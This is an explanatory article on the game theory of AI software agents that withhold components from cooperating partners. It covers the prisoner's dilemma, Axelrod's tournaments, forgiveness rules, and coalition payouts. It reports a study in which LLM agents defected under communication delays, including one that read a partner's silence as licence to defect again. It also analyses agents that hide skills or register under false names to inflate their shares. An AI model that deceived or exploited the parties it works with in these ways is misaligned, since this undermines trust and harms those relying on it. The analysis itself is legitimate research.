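# Withholding and retaliation between cooperating AI agents

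## When keeping something back pays, and what deters it

When two software agents cooperate, each often has something the other needs. For example, two companies that repair kitchen appliances might each run a purchasing agent. One, the price agent, keeps a current list of suppliers' parts and prices. The other, the parts agent, has a program that identifies a part number from a photograph of the broken part. Every morning, the price agent sends the day's list and the parts agent sends the latest version of its program. One morning, the price agent takes the new version but leaves the cheapest supplier off the list it sends back.

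A *component* is anything an agent holds that is useful to its partners, such as data, a skill, a tool, a contact or access to a machine. *Withholding* means keeping a component from partners who expect it or have asked for it, while still taking part in the cooperation. It is *strategic* if the agent does it to gain something, rather than because it failed to notice the request, understand it or deliver. *Retaliation* is a damaging response to a partner's withholding or breach, most often withholding in return. In a *split*, the cooperation ends because the partners stop dealing with the withholder, or leave and carry on without it. These terms apply to dealings among agents, not to an AI system hiding an ability from the humans who evaluate it.

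*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, describes information as "a strategic asset", and any selfish agent has a reason to protect what it alone knows. Today's agents also fail to share information because they communicate badly. As they improve, according to the survey, their incentives to keep information private will probably become the more important limit on what they share.

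### The sharing game

Game theorists study this kind of temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the player who cooperated gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists usually also require that 2R > T + S, so that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

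Sharing components fits a simple version of this, the donation game. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, describe it with two numbers: cooperating costs the giver c and brings the receiver b, with b larger than c, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Let a shared component be worth b = 4 to the agent that receives it and cost c = 1 to the agent that gives it. The cost may be computing time, or the edge an agent loses once its partner knows what it knows. An agent's payoff in one round is then:

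| | Partner shares | Partner withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shares** | R = b − c = 3 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Agent withholds** | T = b = 4 | P = 0 |

Suppose the agents meet only once. If the parts agent shares, the price agent gets 4 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If the parts agent withholds, the price agent gets 0 by withholding and −1 by sharing. Either way, the price agent gets 1 more by withholding, because sharing takes 1 from its payoff. The parts agent has the same payoffs, so both withhold and get 0, though each would have got 3 if both had shared.

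*Enabling Data Exchange in Interactive State Estimation under Privacy Constraints* (Belmega, Sankar and Poor, 2014) models two operators who run neighbouring parts of an electricity grid. Each operator's measurements depend partly on the state of the other's network, so each could estimate its own state more accurately with the other's data. But sending data improves only the receiver's estimate, and it leaks information about the sender. In a single exchange, each operator therefore does better by sending nothing, whatever the other does. A central controller could dictate how much each must share, or a moderator could pay them for the information they leak. The paper also examines whether the operators might share data without either remedy.

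### What the threat of retaliation can do

Agents might share if they expect to meet again. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance after each round that there will be another. When rounds repeat, an agent can base its next move on what its partner did. Two rules for doing this matter most. Under *tit-for-tat*, an agent shares in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Under *permanent retaliation*, which game theorists call grim trigger, an agent shares until the first breach and never again.

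Suppose the parts agent follows permanent retaliation and the price agent knows this. If the price agent always shares, it gets 3 in this round, 3 in the next with probability δ, 3 in the one after that with probability δ², and so on. The sum is 3/(1 − δ). If it withholds, it gets 4 now and 0 in every later round. Sharing is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which means δ ≥ 0.25. For any prisoner's dilemma the comparison is

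R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the sharing game this fraction is simply c/b.

A threshold of 0.25 is low, since agents with that continuation probability meet for only 1.33 rounds on average, and each round has a 75% chance of being their last. The threat of retaliation still deters withholding, because an agent that withholds gains 1 now but loses 3 in every later round. *Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (2025) applies the same formula to a common choice of payoffs, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, which gives a higher threshold of 0.5.

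Tit-for-tat also has a threshold of 0.25, even though it lets a withholder restore sharing. An agent that withholds once gets 4, then gets −1 in the next round by sharing while its partner withholds, and then returns to 3. Compared with sharing in both rounds, it gains 1 and then loses 4. This match between the two rules is peculiar to the donation game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/3 for tit-for-tat and 0.5 for permanent retaliation. The rules also differ when a single shared component looks withheld, which ends sharing for good under permanent retaliation and can start a cycle of punishments under tit-for-tat.

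Belmega and colleagues proved the equivalent result for the grid operators. Sharing under permanent retaliation is stable if the continuation probability exceeds the harm from the extra leakage divided by the value of the data received, a ratio that corresponds to c/b. Unlike players in the two-move game, their operators also choose *how much* to share. In their numerical example, no agreement was better for both operators than not sharing when both gave accuracy a low weight relative to privacy, but even full disclosure could be sustained when both gave it five times that weight. Unequal agreements needed a continuation probability close to one, and if they were too unequal, one operator would refuse them however long the relationship.

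Agents above the threshold may still not share. Belmega and colleagues also proved that never sharing is stable at every continuation probability, because an operator that expects silence can do no better than stay silent. When the parts agent carries out its threat, its own earnings fall from 3 a round to 0, as do the price agent's. The threat is still credible, because sharing with a partner that has stopped sharing would earn −1. With only two agents, a split also earns each of them 0. With more than two, the others may do better by making a deal among themselves. In the theory of coalitions, the core is the set of divisions of earnings that give no subgroup this reason to leave.

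Real components also differ in b and c, so an agent may share most of what it has and keep back the rest. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, found this among engineers at American steel minimills, plants that make steel from scrap. Ten of the eleven firms in his sample said they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. When another firm called for help, an engineer kept back anything that seemed vital to his own firm's position. He shared what was useful but not crucial if the caller seemed likely to be of use later, and might even run a special computer simulation for him. Managers at two of the firms told von Hippel that the trade "must be reciprocal". The exception, Quanex, said it had nothing to learn from the others (some of them disputed this), which in the sharing game means its b was zero. These are the firms' own accounts, mostly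 given over the telephone, and von Hippel could check them only against one another.

### Withholding that nobody sees

The parts agent often won't know that its partner withheld something, although the discussion so far has assumed that it finds out by the end of the round. Withholding is an omission, so it may leave no evidence. A price list without the cheapest supplier looks like any other price list. If the parts agent asks for a particular supplier and is told there is none, it can't easily tell whether its partner lacks the component or is withholding it.

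Suppose the parts agent notices only after k rounds of withholding. Until then it goes on sharing, and the price agent collects 4 a round for k rounds before retaliation cuts it to 0. The total is 4(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), against 3/(1 − δ) for sharing throughout. Sharing is at least as good when δᵏ ≥ 1/4, and in general when

δ ≥ (c/b)^(1/k).

| Rounds before the partner notices (k) | Lowest δ that deters withholding | Average length of the relationship at that δ |
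|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.3 rounds |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 5 | 0.76 | 4.1 rounds |
| 10 | 0.87 | 7.7 rounds |
| 20 | 0.93 | 14.9 rounds |

Spot checks deter withholding better than this table suggests. Say the parts agent has a 20% chance in each round of catching a partner that withholds, so detection takes five rounds on average. The threshold is then c/(c + 0.2(b − c)) = 0.625, well below the 0.76 for a delay of exactly five rounds. A withholder facing random checks might be caught in the first round and lose the gains from every later one. That risk outweighs the chance of going undetected for a long time, because the later rounds may never happen.

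Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, tested late detection with language models. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma, choosing once a second. Each choice took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds, with ten trials for each delay. The instructions mentioned the delay and told each agent to maximise its own reward, but did not suggest exploiting anything.

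Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay and fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, as the formula predicts. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent that had defected took its partner's lack of response as a sign of "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and chose to defect again. At 15 and 20 seconds, cooperation partly recovered, which the formula does not explain. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to the very agreeable personality their prompts gave the agents. They argue that an agent that defected would soon return to cooperating, and that when retaliation was slow, these lapses set off fewer chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation. A small simulation that combined tit-for-tat with a temptation proportional to the delay produced the same U-shaped curve. The explanation is plausible, but a one-minute game has room for only three 20-second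 delays, so some of the recovery may come from the time limit. The fall at moderate delays is better supported, though ten trials with a single personality profile are still weak evidence.

Nishimoto and colleagues cite a proof by Drew Fudenberg and co-authors that players who see each other's moves late can still sustain cooperation if they wait long enough before responding.

### Components that cannot be taken back

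Once the parts agent has copied a data set or a piece of code, the price agent cannot get it back, so it cannot deter withholding by threatening to take back what it has shared. Permanent retaliation lowers a withholder's payoff by 3 a round only because each round would otherwise have brought it a new component worth 4. If the partner has already handed over everything it will ever have, later rounds are worth 0 with or without retaliation, and an agent loses nothing by withholding.

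The parts agent needs a new price list every morning because prices go stale, but the price agent can keep using a program it already has. If version 12 recognises parts well enough, the price agent can take it and lose interest in version 13, so the threat to withhold version 13 no longer deters it. Disclosing a technique can also be irreversible. One of von Hippel's steel firms was the only minimill able to roll a certain shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton for several years, until its production people explained the technique to a competitor at an industry meeting, to the fury of its sales department.

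An agent can still threaten to withhold a resource later if it lends the resource rather than giving it away. For example, the parts agent could run its partner's photographs through the program on its own machine instead of sending the program, so that it could cut off access at any time.

When the partner needs its own copy of a component, the agent can deliver it in instalments, so that the partner always has something to lose by withholding. Suppose both agents divide what they hold into pieces, each r times the size of the one before, and that the receiver's gain and the giver's loss from each piece are proportional to its size. Per unit of the current piece, continuing to share is then worth (b − c)/(1 − δr) and withholding is worth b, so sharing is at least as good when δr ≥ c/b. With δ = 0.9 and c/b = 0.25, r can be as low as 0.28. The first instalment can then hold 72% of the whole,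 the second 20% and the third under 6%. The prospect of the later pieces makes it safe to hand over most of the component at the start.

*Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) finds a similar pattern under a different assumption, that disclosure costs the same however much an agent reveals. Two players each hold information the other wants. The exchange has to be gradual and open-ended. The players share most of the information early, and later disclosures only compensate them for costs they have already borne.

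Instalments also help in a one-way sale. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) studies a seller whose only way to prove its information is valuable is to reveal it, after which the buyer has no reason to pay. The paper shows when the seller does best by giving part away at the start and selling the rest in small pieces. Even then, the seller captures only part of the value unless a third party mediates. Small steps also limit what an agent loses to a partner it has misjudged. In *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021), neither party knows whether the other is a friend, whose interests match its own, or an enemy, whose gain is its loss. A long, gradual disclosure can leave both better off.

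All of this requires a component that can be divided into useful pieces. Hörner and Skrzypacz, in a 2010 draft of their paper, assumed from the outset that evidence was divisible. A data set is easy to divide, but if the component is a password, or a program that won't run until the last file arrives, the partner gets all of the value with the final instalment.

### A known last round

In theory, instalments can keep shrinking forever, but a file is finite, so one instalment must be the last. If both agents know which one it is, they face the single-round game in that round, and both withhold because no later round remains in which to retaliate. The threat of retaliation then can't deter withholding in the round before, since each agent will withhold in the last round whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. In a ten-round sharing game, two agents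 that share throughout earn 30 each, and one of them could earn 31 by withholding only in round ten. If both follow this reasoning fully, they withhold in every round and earn nothing.

Belmega and colleagues proved this for their grid operators: if the final stage is known, neither shares more than the required minimum at any stage, even if grid conditions change along the way. *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?*, a forum post, makes the same argument by comparing strategies. A version of tit-for-tat that withholds in the last round beats the ordinary one, a version that withholds in the last two rounds beats that, and so on back to the first round. The post also notes that a known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to cause this. Two agents whose contract may lapse on any day, but on 31 December at the latest, are therefore in the same position as two with a fixed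 term. The threat in the earlier sections holds because no round is ever certain to be the last.

People do not reliably play as the backward argument predicts. In 1950 Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play a hundred rounds, and the two often cooperated. Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments soon afterwards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* records that neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects played as predicted. The argument requires each agent to be certain that its partner will reason all the way to the end, and to stay certain after watching that partner share for eight rounds in a row. A modest doubt is enough to defeat it. Sharing in round nine of ten lowers the price agent's payoff by 1, but raises it by 4 in round ten if the parts agent follows tit-for-tat to the end. The price agent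 should therefore share if it thinks the chance of that is above one in four.

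## Axelrod's tournaments and the cost of one breach

A threshold for δ helps an agent that knows how its partner will respond to withholding. An agent that meets many partners usually doesn't know this, and needs one rule that earns well across all of them. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for such a rule by asking researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to write computer programs that would play it against one another. He published the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

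Fourteen programs entered. Each played 200 moves against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against RANDOM, a program that cooperated half the time at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so two programs that always cooperated earned 600 each and two that always defected earned 200 each. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport and won with an average of 504 points a match. The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few moves. The lowest-scoring nice program averaged 472 points, and the best of the others averaged 401.

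Axelrod then held a second tournament, whose entrants had read his analysis of the first. It had 63 programs, including RANDOM, and the same payoffs, but the players no longer knew which move would be the last. The rules gave each game a 0.00346 chance of ending after every move. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that in practice Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again, and it won again. In his 1984 book, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod wrote that it won because it is nice, it retaliates, it forgives, and its partners can easily work out what it is doing.

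Tit-for-tat won without outscoring its opponent in any match. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it can at best tie. Its total was high because both sides scored well in most of its matches. Its lowest score in the first tournament was 225, against a program called JOSS.

### The match with JOSS

JOSS, by the Swiss mathematician Johann Joss, was tit-for-tat with one change. It always defected after its partner defected, but after its partner cooperated, it still defected about one time in ten. In the terms of the sharing game, it took everything its partner gave and now and then kept something back. Axelrod printed one of its games against tit-for-tat:

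| Moves | JOSS | Tit-for-tat | JOSS's points | Tit-for-tat's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 8–24 | Defects on even moves | Defects on odd moves | 45 | 40 |
| 25–200 | Defects | Defects | 176 | 176 |
| **Total** | | | **241** | **236** |

On move 6, JOSS defected unprovoked, following its one-in-ten rule. Tit-for-tat copied that defection on move 7, while JOSS copied tit-for-tat's earlier cooperation. On move 8 they swapped roles, because each again copied the other's previous move. That one defection set off 19 moves of alternating defections, in which the players averaged 2.5 points each per move instead of 3.

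On move 25 it was tit-for-tat's turn to defect and JOSS's turn to cooperate, but JOSS defected too. Neither program ever cooperates right after the other defects, so both defected for the remaining 175 moves. JOSS had started only two of these defections, and every other defection by either program copied the opponent's previous move. Together they earned 477 points out of a possible 1,200.

JOSS's timing in this game was fairly typical. With a one-in-ten chance of breaching, the first breach comes on about move 11 on average, and the breach that ends cooperation comes on about move 30. JOSS averaged 230 points to tit-for-tat's 225 over their five games, but tit-for-tat won the tournament and JOSS came twelfth out of fifteen.

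A different response to JOSS would not have helped much unless it was more lenient. The entry that used permanent retaliation earned 213 points against JOSS, a little less than tit-for-tat. Rudy Nydegger's program, which based each move on the last three rounds, earned 374, and JOSS earned 409 against it. But Nydegger's program earned only 158 against DOWNING, while tit-for-tat earned 597. DOWNING estimated how strongly its partner reacted to defection and exploited partners that seemed not to react.

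### One mistake between two cooperators

JOSS was designed to defect, but an accident can start the same cycle. Suppose the price agent and the parts agent both follow tit-for-tat, and one day a software fault drops a supplier from the price list. The next day, the parts agent withholds its program while the price agent sends a complete list. The day after that, the price agent withholds in return. Each agent's payoff alternates between 4 and −1, averaging 1.5 a round, which is half of what it earned before the fault. The cycle continues for as long as both agents follow tit-for-tat without another fault.

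More errors do not bring the average back up to 3. Suppose each agent has a small probability ε, independent of the other's, of doing the opposite of what it intended. In any round the pair is in one of three conditions: both share, one shares while the other withholds, or both withhold. Without errors, agents that are both sharing or both withholding continue to do so, and if only one is sharing, they keep alternating.

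If both agents are sharing, a mistake by either one starts the alternation, so sharing breaks down at a rate of about 2ε per round. If they are alternating, the result depends on which agent makes the mistake. If the agent due to retaliate shares by mistake, both share from then on. If the agent due to share withholds by mistake, both withhold, as JOSS and tit-for-tat did from move 25. Each of these happens at a rate of about ε. If both are withholding, a mistake by either one restarts the alternation, again at a rate of about 2ε.

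Over a long time, the pair must stop sharing as often as it starts again. It stops at a rate of 2ε and starts again from the alternation at only ε, so it must spend twice as long alternating as sharing. By the same argument, it spends twice as long alternating as it spends with both withholding. The pair therefore spends a quarter of the time sharing, half alternating and a quarter with both withholding. Each agent withholds in half of the alternating rounds, so all four outcomes in the payoff table are equally frequent, and the average payoff is (3 + 4 − 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5, the same as if both agents decided by tossing coins.

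Since ε cancels out, a lower error rate only delays the loss. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) likewise found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The delay can still matter if two agents deal with each other only briefly. If each agent errs in 1% of rounds and δ is 0.9, about five pairs in six finish their dealings without an error. But two agents that deal with each other every day for years should expect the full loss.

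### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to forgive some breaches. Under *generous tit-for-tat*, if an agent's partner has just withheld, the agent still shares with probability g. One slip then starts a series of 1/g breaches on average, including the slip itself, instead of an endless one. Molander showed that an agent can be somewhat generous in this way without exposing itself to exploitation.

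How much is safe depends on the payoffs. Take agents that expect a very long relationship, and consider a partner that withholds once and then goes back to sharing. It gains T − R in the first round. In the next, it gets S instead of R unless the agent forgives it, so it expects to lose (1 − g)(R − S). The breach doesn't pay if this loss is at least as large as the gain. A partner might instead withhold in every round, and then it gets T when the agent forgives and P when it doesn't. That doesn't pay if gT + (1 − g)P is no more than R. Both conditions hold when

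g ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

In the sharing game both terms equal 3/4. With Axelrod's payoffs they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. The limit on forgiveness is lower if the relationship may end soon. In the sharing game it becomes 1 − c/(δb), which reaches zero at δ = 0.25. At that point even plain tit-for-tat only just deters withholding.

At the limit, a partner in the sharing game earns 3 a round in the long run whatever it does, so it has no reason to share. An agent should therefore forgive less often than that. With g = 1/2, a partner that always withholds earns 2 a round, less than the 3 it would get by sharing, but the generous agent loses 0.5 a round for as long as this goes on. Against JOSS, the same agent would average about 2.36 a round and JOSS about 2.82. Under tit-for-tat, cooperation would collapse and both would end up with 0. If JOSS stopped withholding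 from the generous agent, both would earn 3 a round, so its withholding lowers the generous agent's earnings more than its own.

*Contrite tit-for-tat* avoids this loss by tracking which agent withheld first. An agent that withholds without provocation loses its good standing, and regains it by sharing. An agent withholds only if it is in good standing and its partner is not. Suppose the price agent withholds by accident. The parts agent retaliates in the next round, but the price agent shares because it has lost its good standing. In the round after that, both share. A partner that always withholds gets nothing after its first success, just as it would from tit-for-tat. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) proves that a modified tit-for-tat can be evolutionarily stable when players sometimes err, meaning that no rare alternative can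 spread through a population that uses it. The same is true of always defecting, so mistakes do not by themselves lead a population out of mutual withholding.

Contrition works only if the agent that made the mistake knows it did. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found in *The logic of contrition* that the rule overcomes errors of implementation much better than tit-for-tat when both players use it, but that it is vulnerable to errors of perception. Suppose the price agent sends a complete list and a line is lost on the way. The parts agent believes its partner has withheld, and retaliates. The price agent believes it has done nothing wrong, so it treats the retaliation as a new breach and retaliates too. The agents are again taking turns punishing each other, and each considers all its own punishments justified. This weakness is serious when the breach is an omission, because the two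 sides may easily disagree about whether it happened.

A third rule, *win-stay, lose-shift* (also known as Pavlov), ignores blame. An agent repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two highest payoffs, and otherwise switches. If the price agent withholds by mistake, it gets 4 and so withholds again. The parts agent gets −1 and switches to withholding. Both now get 0, so both switch and share again from the following round. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* that the rule did unexpectedly well in simulations where successful strategies multiplied and mutated.

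Against a partner that always withholds, win-stay, lose-shift shares every other round, because earning 0 counts as a loss and makes it switch. It also exploits partners that share unconditionally. If it withholds from one by accident, it gets 4 and keeps withholding until another error interrupts it.

The table compares the rules in the sharing game. Its second column gives the long-run average when two agents use the same rule and each errs in 1% of rounds. The last two columns give the average per round, without errors, when an agent using the rule meets a partner that always withholds.

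| Rule | Each agent, both using the rule | Agent using the rule | Partner that always withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/2 | 2.94 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 3/4 | 2.96 | −0.75 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.91 | −0.5 | 2 |

All the repairs recover nearly the whole loss, so the choice between them depends mostly on the partners. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the repairs in tournaments and simulations. Generosity worked well when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrition restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation. This makes sense because a contrite agent can end a cycle it started by mistake, but not one started by a plain tit-for-tat partner.

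Wu and Axelrod also found that win-stay, lose-shift was not robust, perhaps partly because of Axelrod's payoffs. Under these payoffs, a partner that always defects against win-stay, lose-shift alternates between 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. The rule therefore deters a persistent withholder in the sharing game but not in Axelrod's game. This is compatible with its success in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, because a strategy that spreads through a population mostly meets copies of itself.

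### How much tit-for-tat's win depended on the tournament

Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, argue that Axelrod's result depended on the tournament's format, its scoring and the payoffs he chose. They took the published scores of the first tournament and divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way. The winner of each group went on to a final. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport (a different Rapoport), reached the final more often than any other program, but won only 11% of these tournaments. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and one by Amnon Rapoport and William Stein won 25%.

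The reason seems to be that both programs defected at the end of the game. Each scored 600 against tit-for-tat's 595, which is the result when a program cooperates for 198 moves and then defects on the last two. The defector earns 5 points and then 1, the same total as for two rounds of cooperation, while its partner loses 5 points. In a final among programs that otherwise all cooperate, a difference that small decides the winner. When Rapoport and colleagues matched the eight nice programs against one another, tit-for-tat tied for last, but it was only about 4 points behind the winner out of nearly 4,800. So the reanalysis mainly shows the effect of a known last move, which Axelrod had removed from his second tournament.

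The objection about scoring depends partly on what an agent wants. Tit-for-tat won no matches, so it would have come last if Axelrod had counted wins. Across the fifteen programs, Rapoport and colleagues found no significant correlation between matches won and points. Points are the better measure for an agent that wants its partners' components for its own use. A company dealing with a direct competitor may care more about staying ahead of it, and would then count JOSS's 241 to 236 result as a success.

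Their own evidence supports their point about payoffs less well. They suggest that tit-for-tat might not win if a single defection harmed the victim far more, but they did not run a tournament with those payoffs. They do cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

A program's success also depended on which other programs entered. In the first tournament, the order of the eight nice programs depended largely on how they scored against just two others, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". One was DOWNING, against which tit-for-tat earned 597 points and permanent retaliation only 207. Knight and colleagues got the surviving Fortran code from the second tournament running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the time, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won most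 of the rest. The field was also unusually cooperative. Programs cooperated on 75% of moves, and many entrants, knowing that tit-for-tat had won before, had designed theirs to cooperate with it.

Axelrod's advice not to breach first holds up fairly well. Nice programs, which never breach first, won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments that Rapoport and colleagues constructed. His case for retaliating and then forgiving also holds up, but copying the partner's last move exactly, as tit-for-tat does, is often not the best way. When Knight and colleagues added a set of more recent strategies to the second tournament, two generous versions of tit-for-tat came first and third, and tit-for-tat itself came fourth. The version that came third forgave a third of breaches, the limit for these payoffs.

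Borufsen's program came second in that field. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of alternating punishment and recover from mutual defection. Every 25 moves it checks how often its partner has cooperated, and switches to defecting if the partner looks random or hostile. This check protects it against a partner that keeps withholding, which a fixed chance of forgiveness does not do.

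In a much larger contest of 272 strategies, machine-trained programs took most of the top places. They cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. Borufsen's program was the best of the 1980 entries, in 16th place. When Knight and colleagues reran the original field with a 1% chance of error on each move, tit-for-tat fell from first place to below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The winner cooperated on 61% of moves, compared with 65% for the whole field and 70% for tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues note that this test is not entirely fair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have made their programs more forgiving if the rules had included errors.

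## Software agents that hide skills from a coalition

In a group of three or more agents, whether the others leave one that hides skills depends on what they could earn by themselves and on how the group divides its earnings.

A *coalition* is a group of agents that pool their components and divide what they earn. Its *value* is the total it can earn using only its members' components, whatever agents outside it do. A division is in the *core* if it pays out exactly what the whole group earns and gives every smaller coalition at least what that coalition could earn by leaving.

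### Three agents and a hidden component

Suppose agents A, B and C earn 12 a month when they share every component, and split it equally. B and C could earn 7 without A. A could earn 6 with either of the others, or 3 alone. B and C would each earn nothing alone. The equal split is in the core because each agent gets 4 and each pair gets 8, which is more than that agent or pair could earn by itself.

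A now hides one of its components, x, and uses it to make 3 privately. Without x, the group earns 8. The three agents still split this equally, so each gets 2.67 and A has 5.67 in total. Hiding x reduces the group's earnings by 4, but A bears only a third of that loss and keeps all 3 that it makes privately.

B and C together get 5.33, but they could earn 7 as a pair, so they leave and make 3.5 each. A then has only the 3 it makes privately, so all three end up with less than 4.

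| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shares everything, equal split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| A hides x, equal split | 5.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 11 |
| B and C leave | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| A hides x, but B and C get larger shares | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 11 |

B and C can tell that leaving would raise their earnings from 2.67 to 3.5, even if they never find out that A hid anything. Their threat to leave is therefore credible even if they care only about earnings. In the sharing game, by contrast, an agent has to notice withholding before it can retaliate.

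### How new shares could have prevented the split

The last row of the table shows that the split was avoidable. Even with x hidden, the three agents make 11 in total if they stay together and 10 if they separate. A could have offered B and C 3.5 each out of the group's 8. B and C would have lost nothing by staying, and A would have kept the remaining 1 plus its private 3.

Once B and C insist on the 7 they could earn without A, A can get at most 4 while hiding x. A had the same 4 before it hid anything, so its extra 1.67 came from the equal split, not from x being worth more in private. If A shares x, the group earns 12 and A can ask for up to 5. All three would do better if A revealed x for a slightly larger share, such as 4.2 for A and 3.9 for each of the others, than if they settled on new shares with x still hidden.

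Agents with a fixed rule for dividing earnings can't make such a deal. If their software always divides by three, B and C can only accept 2.67 or leave. A fixed share also tempts A to hide skills, since B and C bear most of the group's resulting loss.

Lost trust can prevent the deal even when the shares are flexible. An offer of 3.5 each only matches what B and C could earn by leaving, so a small doubt about A is enough to make them go. A can offer them at most 4 each, which leaves it with the 3 it could make alone. B and C would then get 8 in total, 1 more than they would earn as a pair. If checking on A costs them more than 1 a month, no division of the 8 will keep the group together. A promise to share x from now on could, but only if B and C believed it.

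### Paying agents for what they add

Instead of splitting its earnings equally, the group could pay each agent according to its contribution. The standard measure of contribution is the *Shapley value*. If agents join the group one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the group's earnings when it joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

In the example, A adds 3 if it joins first, 6 if it joins second and 5 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so A's Shapley value is the average, 4.67. B and C get 3.67 each. Now suppose A hides x, and each pair that includes A earns only 3 without x. A then adds 0 if it joins first, 3 if second and 1 if last, so its share falls to 1.33. Adding the 3 it earns privately brings its total to 4.33, which is less than the 4.67 it would get by sharing x.

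Hiding a component can never raise an agent's own Shapley value. The value depends on what groups earn with and without the agent. Hiding a component can lower what they earn with the agent but doesn't change what they earn without it.

But an agent may gain by pretending to be several agents. In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005) studied companies that meet on the internet and form temporary partnerships to fill orders too large for any one of them. Each agent declares its skills to a coordinator, which divides the earnings. A "skill" can also be a resource, so it corresponds to a component. The coordinator knows what every set of skills would earn, but not who has which skills. An agent can't claim a skill it lacks, because the others would find out when they asked it to use the skill. It can hide a skill, register under several false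 names, or collude with other agents to register as one.

Suppose a repair job worth 1 needs a price list, a program that identifies parts, and a courier account. The price agent has the list, and the parts agent has the program and the account. Neither can do the job alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the parts agent registers the program and the account under separate names, there seem to be three agents, each essential. Each name then gets 1/3, so the parts agent collects 2/3.

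Yokoo and colleagues used this example to prove that no rule can pay out all the earnings, treat agents with equivalent roles equally and make false names unprofitable. Equal treatment gives each agent half the earnings when two register and a third when three do, so the agent with two components can always raise its share from half to two thirds by registering them under separate names.

False names can also backfire. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) analyses groups in which each agent contributes some amount of a resource, such as money or time, and the group succeeds if the total reaches a quota. Suppose three agents offer two hours of computing time each, and one of them registers as two agents with an hour each. If the job needs all six hours, the splitting agent's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the job needs five hours, that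 share falls to 1/6, and if it needs four, the share stays the same. Aziz and colleagues proved that splitting into two names can at most double an agent's share, but that in a large group the agent can lose nearly all of it.

When the job needs everything that every agent has, an agent always gains by splitting itself into several agents under false names. Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, point out that every agent then has the same reason to split, and that if they all do, their shares become equal again.

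### Paying for components instead of agents

A coordinator can pay for each skill as though it were a separate agent, and give every agent the total for the skills it declared. Yokoo and colleagues showed that agents then gain nothing from using false names or colluding. But an agent can profit from hiding a skill, even if it has no private use for that skill.

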